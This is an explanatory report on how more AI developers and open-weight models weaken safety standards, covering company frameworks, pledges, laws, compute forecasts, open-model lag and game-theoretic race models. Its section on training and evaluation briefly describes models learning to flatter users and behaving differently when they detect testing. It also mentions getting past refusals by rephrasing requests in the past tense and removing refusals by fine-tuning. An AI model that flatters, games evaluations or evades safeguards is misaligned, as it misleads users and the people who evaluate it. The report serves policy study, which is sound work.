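# How the spread of AI development weakens safety and alignment standards

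## What are AI safety standards, and how could more developers weaken them?

AI safety standards are rules about how organisations test, safeguard and release AI models. They matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These models can write, program and answer questions across many fields. Companies write some of the rules for themselves and agree on others jointly, and legislators set the rest. Almost all of these rules date from September 2023 or later.

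A developer is an organisation that trains AI models, as opposed to one that only builds products on somebody else's model. More organisations, of more kinds, have become able to build, copy or modify powerful models, a trend usually called proliferation. Proliferation makes access cheaper and lets more people study how the models behave. It may also weaken safety standards, either because developers relax their own precautions when rivals are close behind, or because more of the models come from developers to whom no standard applies.

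### From training to release

A frontier model starts with pre-training. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a run is its training compute, and several laws use it to define whom they cover.

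A model fresh from pre-training is good at predicting what comes next in a text, but it isn't reliably helpful and doesn't reliably refuse dangerous requests, such as for help poisoning someone. Developers use alignment training to try to teach it both behaviors. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Ratings are a flawed guide, though, because people like flattery and a model can learn to flatter. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who shows a model a haiku with the wrong number of syllables and gets only praise.

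The developer then evaluates the model, using structured tests of what it can do or how it tends to behave. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In others, known as red-teaming, testers look for inputs that make the model misbehave. The most important evaluations for safety standards test for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Finding no problems is fairly weak evidence that a model is safe. Researchers have got past refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Thorough evaluation is therefore slow, and because there is no obvious point at which a developer has done enough, a good deal is left to its discretion.

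Alignment training doesn't always prevent harmful behavior, so developers add other safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as refusal training, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, account monitoring, and protection of the weights against theft. Developers combine these measures because none is reliable alone. Safeguards remain a burden after release because filters use computing power and strict enforcement can get in the way of legitimate research.

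Developers usually publish a model card or system card along with a model. This report describes how they trained the model, what the evaluations found and which limitations they know about. Outsiders often have little else to judge the model by, since developers keep much of the relevant information private.

### Who builds powerful models, and who changes them

Frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Close followers reach a similar level somewhat later. They sometimes use distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, but it helps others catch up, even with models whose owners keep the weights secret.

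Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Many of these developers, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also close followers, but a frontier developer can publish an open-weight model too, as OpenAI did in August 2025. A developer that sells access over the internet can monitor for misuse, fix faults and cut users off. A developer that has published the weights cannot do any of this reliably, and it cannot recall the copies.

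Companies, researchers and hobbyists also modify other people's models. They are not developers in the strict sense, but they can remove refusals that the original developer put in with a modest amount of further training. Most of them want a model that is better at something like legal drafting or a neglected language, though a few want to remove the refusals.

### Company frameworks, joint pledges and laws

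The oldest current rules are in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic (2023) announced the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, and credited the idea to ARC Evals, the research group now called METR. The policy sorted models into levels loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised not to release a level-3 model if expert attackers could still get meaningful help from it in causing a catastrophe, and accepted that it might have to pause training if capabilities advanced faster than its precautions. It also hoped for a race to the top, in which competitors copy one another's better safety practices to win staff, customers or trust.

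Most later frameworks have the same if-then form. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes one of OpenAI's thresholds, the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that passes this threshold, and requires them during development if the model passes a higher, "critical" threshold. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. It is probably the hardest promise in a framework to keep, since rivals are not obliged to stop at the same time.

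On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed a joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all sixteen, including Amazon, China's Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, to publish a framework before the next summit in France, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model. Only three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had a detailed framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The pledge is voluntary, as is a separate one that seventeen Chinese companies made in December 2024.

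The Seoul commitments did lead developers to publish frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with one by October. METR's count two months later was twelve, which leaves out Shanghai AI Lab. But METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had published none by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

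Laws are the newest layer of AI safety standards. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

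The layers depend on one another. The Seoul pledge mostly commits companies to writing a framework, and the Californian act makes the framework a legal duty but lets each company choose its own thresholds. A company that loosens its thresholds would therefore seem to loosen its own legal obligations. Companies often rewrite these documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, starting with the original from September 2023.

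### Coverage, strictness and compliance

How much good a standard does depends on whom it covers, how strict it is and whether anyone follows it.

A list of signatories doesn't show which models a safety pledge covers. The Seoul pledge, kept in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". That threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. Read literally, the pledge doesn't cover a signatory's new model that only equals last year's best, even if last year's best was dangerous.

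Strictness varies even among companies with a framework. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight. At the highest level of risk, Meta's framework requires the company to stop development, while NVIDIA's lists as requirements a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee.

It is hardest to check whether companies do what they have promised. Bengio and colleagues report that no standardised external audits exist, and that a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. Outsiders can easily see when a signatory has no framework, but a company that publishes a good framework and then rushes its evaluations may look to them much like one that takes its time.

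Some weaknesses in safety standards have nothing to do with the number of developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures to apply agreed methods from problems on which there is no scientific consensus yet. A developer with no rivals would still face the second kind of problem, so a weak standard is not by itself evidence that competition weakened it.

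### Competitive pressure and the coverage gap

Competitive pressure is the incentive to cut precautions because rivals may gain from a developer's delay. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, while much of the harm from releasing a dangerous model would fall on third parties. A race to the bottom occurs when competitors lower their precautions in response to one another until all have weaker precautions than they wanted. Google DeepMind argues in its framework, in a passage that Williams and colleagues quote, that certain precautions lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Even a conscientious company could therefore cut such a precaution because it no longer did much good.

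A coverage gap, meaning the developers or models that a standard does not cover or covers only on paper, can open without any such change of behaviour. It grows whenever a developer outside the standard learns to build what only developers under it could build before.

In a hypothetical group of five developers, A to E, only A, B and C can at first build a model that would seriously help someone plan a cyberattack. All three have agreed to test every model for eight weeks before release. A year later, D and E can build such a model too.

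Suppose D and E sign the agreement. Five companies now compete for the same customers, and D releases a model after four weeks of testing, arguing that its automated tests are faster. E does the same to avoid falling behind. A, B and C would all prefer to keep testing for eight weeks, but within a year they also cut to four. All five are still signatories, but they now test their models for half as long as the original signatories did.

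Now suppose that D and E never sign and test for only one week each, while A, B and C keep testing for eight. Two of the five models on the market have then had hardly any testing, even though nobody has lowered their precautions. A reviewer who looked only at A, B and C would find nothing wrong.

| Weeks of testing | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Least-tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
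| Before D and E arrive | 8 | 8 | 8 | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| Competitive pressure | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coverage gap | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Both together | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |

Which outcome is worse depends on the harm. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents, such as bad medical advice, are likely to grow with the number of people who use a poorly guarded model. The average therefore matters for accidents (strictly, an average weighted by use), and with these numbers competitive pressure does more damage. For deliberate misuse, the least-tested model matters more because an attacker needs only one model, so the coverage gap looks worse. This holds only if the attacker knows which model is weakest and can easily switch to it, and Williams and colleagues doubt that either is always true.

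The two problems also need different remedies. A law that held A, B and C to eight weeks would undo the effect of competitive pressure among them, but it would not affect D and E. Bringing D and E into the agreement would close the gap, but would do little good if the agreement let everyone gradually drop to four weeks.

The two can also reinforce each other, as in the table's last row, through marginal risk: the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, such as a competitor's model already on the market. Once E's barely tested model is available, A can argue that releasing its own model with weaker safeguards than before would add little to the existing danger. By October 2025, at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks that referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or by implication. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible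 developer could therefore end up setting the baseline for everyone else, including developers that had not been affected by any gap in coverage.

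## How many organisations can build powerful models, and how fast do others catch up?

Nobody keeps a register of the organisations that can build powerful models, so researchers count the models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They use compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

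### Counting models and developers

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases on AI models and chips, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might have been. Twelve developers had built the 33. Seven are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the other two are France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of the 33. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had passed 10^26 FLOP.

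These numbers are rough because few developers disclose their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Where it has neither, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could easily put a model on the wrong side of the compute threshold.

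Two forecasts project that the number of powerful models will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% intervals). The median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then estimates how many models will exceed each threshold by assuming that the sizes of other models relative to the largest will follow roughly the same pattern as in the past. Much of the growth comes from keeping the threshold fixed while training runs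 get larger. In these projections, 10^26 FLOP is the frontier in 2025 but only average by 2030.

The low end of GovAI's range for 10^25, 103 models by the end of 2028, looks easy to reach. The first 33 models took a little over two years from GPT-4's release, or about 15 a year, and reaching 103 from there would take about 20 a year. Whether the forecasts for 10^26 are on track is much harder to tell. Epoch AI's May 2026 data put xAI's Grok 4 above that threshold, but include no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no longer include one for Claude Opus 4. Any shortfall against the forecast might therefore only mean that developers have become more secretive.

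Both forecasts are also for the number of models, but competitive pressure and coverage gaps depend more on the number of developers. Two hundred models could come from two hundred organisations or from only twelve. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future work.

A count based on compute also misses some of the most important followers. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than a quarter of GPT-4's total. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 were also trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is among the twelve developers, so a law with a compute threshold could miss both.

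### How far behind are open-weight models?

Another measure of proliferation is how long ago a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, first performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. This lag is a reasonable guide to how far behind followers are in general, since many of them publish their weights. It also shows when a capability becomes available to everyone, in copies that nobody can recall.

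Epoch AI has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on its general index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did the same for Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives another estimate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated the lag by comparing the leading Chinese and American models.

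| Estimate | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 |
| Nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8–10 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, best Chinese model | December 2026 | 3 |
| Raschka, best American model | December 2026 | 6 |

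Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary partly because they measure the lag up to different dates. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index that puts old and new models on one scale, then found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before Raschka's cut-off of 3 December. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. When the lag is measured up to a cut-off date, it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had been out for two days at the cut-off and was 177 days behind.

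Epoch AI's four-month figure smooths out this cycle because it is the mean lag since January 2026. That lag is equivalent to 8 points on Epoch's index, or roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gets a similar figure of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its figure is in line with the others.

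The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. The table's figures for public and private benchmarks rest on about 110 comparisons. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing a given score on a benchmark and the first open-weight model passing it. It is nearly twice as long on the private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. Open-weight developers probably train more towards the public tests, either on purpose or because the questions leak into their training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also argues that Chinese open-weight developers pay slightly more attention to benchmark scores, and that closed models tend to be more useful in practice than open ones with similar scores.

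Private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI has also had access to one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, which could have inflated closed models' scores. The true lag in general ability is plausibly between the public and private estimates, but nobody has measured how large these distortions are.

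Cybersecurity is the best-measured dangerous capability. AISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks and found it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step takeover of a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The Decoder reported a lag within the same range, 5.7 months, from a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks.

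Barry's estimate of six to seven months again depends partly on which dates are used to measure the lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and that the lag is counted up to October. GLM-5.3 was already out by mid-September, so counting from release to release, as AISI does, would shorten the lag by at least a month. Some of the scores also come from only a few tests.

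The estimates disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's range fell from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On the 17 public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but that change is too small to settle the question.

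These figures give the age of the closed models that open ones have already matched, so they don't predict when an open model will equal today's best closed model. AISI made this point in July about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. No open-weight model had come close to them at that time. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model had since matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, and that the lag had stayed broadly the same. Open models may be further behind what developers have built than these comparisons suggest, because developers can keep a model to themselves for months before releasing it.

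### Why others catch up

One cause is that the cost of any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Researchers find better training methods, which need less compute for the same result. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a run that costs *C* today will cost *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. Epoch AI reports that estimates of *g* vary between 1.8 and 5.3. For a training run that costs $100 million at the start, this gives the following costs in millions of dollars:

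| Efficiency gain per year | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 100 | 56 | 31 | 17 |
| 3 times | 100 | 33 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 5.3 times | 100 | 19 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

At a rate of 3, near the middle of the range, a well-funded start-up could afford the run after three years. Better chips would reduce the cost further. Epoch AI projects that computing power per dollar will grow about 1.3-fold a year, and the two gains together would bring the final cost to about $1.7 million.

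This price covers only the successful run. A newcomer also has to pay staff and find out what works, which can cost more than the run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

Followers can avoid some of those experiments by copying. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several developers had their own versions within months. Knowing that something is possible seems to help, because it persuades rivals that the effort is worthwhile. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months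 for a new training run.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers, for example from OpenAI to Mistral. But researchers also leave smaller developers for the leaders, which pay better. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. It isn't clear that followers gain more than they lose from this movement.

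Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, more plausibly helps developers who are behind. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored 62.1%, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%. The method needs little data by the standards of the field. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with it.

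*Keeping up with the GPTs* guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably less than tenfold, but says the evidence is patchy. A distilled model may do well on a few benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and developing broad reasoning skills usually still requires large-scale trial and error by the model itself. Leading developers can also withhold their best models from the public, which leaves followers less to copy. According to Interconnects, restrictions on distillation are unlikely to decide whether open models keep up.

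When a finished model's weights can be downloaded, an organisation can skip most of the development work and pay only to adapt and run the model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

However, only a few companies supply good open weights, and they change their minds about releasing them. Baidu abandoned its closed approach after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of becoming more closed and Meta has wavered. Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run into funding trouble first, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that this will affect their models three to nine months later. It also argues that banning strong open models would not work in practice, because training a near-frontier model costs little compared with running one for millions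 of users, so another country would eventually sponsor one if the United States banned their release.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

The researchers Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that the efficiency gains that bring an old capability within reach of more developers also let the biggest spenders get more from their budgets and reach new capabilities first. In the example above, a follower can match the original $100 million model for $3.7 million after three years, but a leader that spends another $100 million then gets the equivalent of 27 times as much compute as before.

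Leaders have also been increasing their compute. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run continues to grow 4.6 times a year. With a threefold annual gain in efficiency, effective compute at the frontier would grow almost 14 times a year. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be ten or eleven months behind. If distillation cut the compute it needed by a factor of three, the lag would shrink to five or six months. This rough estimate assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, but it is close to the lags that testers have measured. It also suggests why followers can stay a few months behind for years without closing the gap in resources.

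In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists five American developers as having the most compute in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so control over the hardware is concentrated in a slightly different group of companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

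The forecasts are much lower when the threshold moves with the frontier. For models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, GovAI's median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's median for 2030, on a similar definition, is 11. So the number of developers at the frontier could stay small, or even shrink, while hundreds of models pass 10^26 FLOP.

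The lead could grow because export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy, and because leading developers can use their best models to speed up their own research. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. But Chinese developers can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and China's own chip production may eventually catch up.

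For safety standards, it matters whether a harm depends on having the best model or on passing a fixed level of ability. A company competing for the most demanding customers cares about its position relative to rivals, so a large lead could relieve some of the pressure to hurry. But an attacker trying to break into an unpatched computer only needs a model that is good enough, no matter how much better the leading model is.

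In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders so that they could fix weaknesses first. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had similarly strong abilities. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, and Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 a little below Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI also got GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Anthropic had stronger models by then, but that did not make GLM-5.3 less useful to an attacker.

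## Why might more competitors lead each developer to take more risk?

Frontier developers are mostly a few months ahead of their followers, and each must decide how much of that lead to use for precautions. Several groups of researchers have modelled this decision as a race, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models are too simple to predict what a particular company will do, but they show which assumptions the worry about competition depends on.

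### One race and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so adding safety reduces its progress by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

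A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability ranges from 0 to *μ*, so *μ* determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, which rarely makes up for a lack of capability if *μ* is 5 but nearly always does if *μ* is 0.1.

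In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research at the time was close to this, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a safety level that no team would want to change on its own while the others kept to it. To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

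- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win replaces a rival's win, which improves the team's expected result from (1 − *e*)*s* to *s*, a difference of *es*. The expected gain is therefore *εes*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

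*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take no risk at all, but five still run a risk of 60%.

The number of teams affects only the loss, *ε*/*n*. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI than a team with a one-in-two chance, because that safety matters only if the team wins. Teams in this version aren't reacting to close rivals, since none of them knows which rivals are close.

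Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger in this case, but under their formula the risk stays at zero as long as *ne* is no greater than *μ*. With *μ* = 1 and enmity of 0.1, ten teams could race without risk, and an eleventh would introduce some. The formula also suggests merging teams and reducing enmity through shared projects or discoveries as remedies.

The model's fixed trade-off between safety and speed is a strong assumption. Some safety work improves the product, as when alignment training makes an AI system more helpful, and a developer would do that work even in an intense race. The model fits precautions that bring no commercial benefit, such as several more weeks of testing for dangerous capabilities.

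### What teams know about one another

The results change if each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. Strong teams can now afford precautions and weak teams cannot. In equilibrium the strongest team always wins, and a team of capability *x* is the strongest with probability (*x*/*μ*)^(*n* − 1). Balancing gain against loss as before leads to

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. A team at the bottom of the range takes almost no precautions. It will probably lose whatever it does, so it gives up little by being reckless.

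If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. If that gap is *Δ* and the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety more than *Δ* below *s*, so its AI would work with a probability just below *s* − *Δ*. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* − *Δ* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore lowers its safety to *Δ*/*e*, where the second team no longer gains by overtaking. At *e* = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses 0.1.

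Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following risks of disaster for *μ* = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know whether they are weak or strong. Such teams choose a moderate level of safety, while a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking more risk.

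Enmity (*e*) and *μ* determine whether the risk is higher when teams know only their own strength or when they know everyone's. When teams know only their own strength, a reckless team can win only if every team is weak, since otherwise a stronger and more careful team would have won. As *μ* grows, it becomes very unlikely that every team is weak. When everyone's strength is public, even a very strong leader cuts its precautions if another team is just behind it. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk is 33% if teams know only their own strength and 42% if they know both. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, however, the risk is lower when everyone's strength is public, as the table shows.

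More teams can reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting teams up for this reason, except in very specific situations, because the separated teams would have to forget how strong the others were.

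In the version with public knowledge, the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e* for a given gap *Δ* between the top two teams, however many teams compete. Extra teams raise the risk only because a larger field is more likely to include one just behind the leader. With *n* teams, the average gap is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which at *μ* = 1 is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. A newcomer that stays well behind the second team makes no difference, and two closely matched teams with no other rivals can take as much risk as teams in a large field.

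Real developers know only partly how capable their rivals are. Benchmarks and public releases show roughly where rivals stand, but a company may have a much stronger model that it hasn't released. If full knowledge is the more accurate assumption, the pressure on the leaders comes from the few developers near the frontier, and the growing number further back adds little.

### Races with many rounds

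In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team chooses its precautions once. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers choose again in every round and copy whichever behaviour has earned the most. Two developers compete for a prize *B*, which stands for supremacy in some area of AI and takes *W* rounds of safe work to win. In each round they also share a smaller income *b* from the products they have so far.

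A developer that plays safe pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while one that plays unsafe avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed *v* (*s* in the paper), so it finishes in *W*/*v* rounds. If it plays unsafe throughout, it has a probability *p* of a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned. If it does so half the time, the probability is *p*/2. In each round, others may also discover the unsafe work, and the developer then earns nothing from that round.

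Han and colleagues model developers who follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. They work out which strategies spread through a population as developers imitate the successful ones.

When the race is short and the prize is huge, the income from each round hardly matters. Two safe developers share the prize and earn an average of *B*/(2*W*) per round each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and earn *vB*/(2*W*), but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. The pair is therefore better off safe when *v*(1 − *p*) < 1, or

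*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

However, that doesn't mean safe behaviour will spread. Against a safe rival, a safe developer earns *B*/(2*W*), and against an unsafe one it earns almost nothing, because it loses the race. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize from a safe rival, worth *vB*/*W* per round, and shares it with an unsafe one, again keeping its earnings with probability 1 − *p*. If both kinds of rival are equally common, safe play does better on average only when 3*v*(1 − *p*) < 1, or

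*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would jointly do better by being safe but unsafe behaviour takes over anyway. Conditional safety doesn't prevent this in a short race, because by the time the careful developer retaliates, the other is already far enough ahead to win, with a lead of one round.

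The dilemma zone grows with the number of developers. For *N* developers the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *v*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. At *v* = 1.5 this gives:

| Developers in the race | Safe behaviour spreads only if the risk of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 98% |

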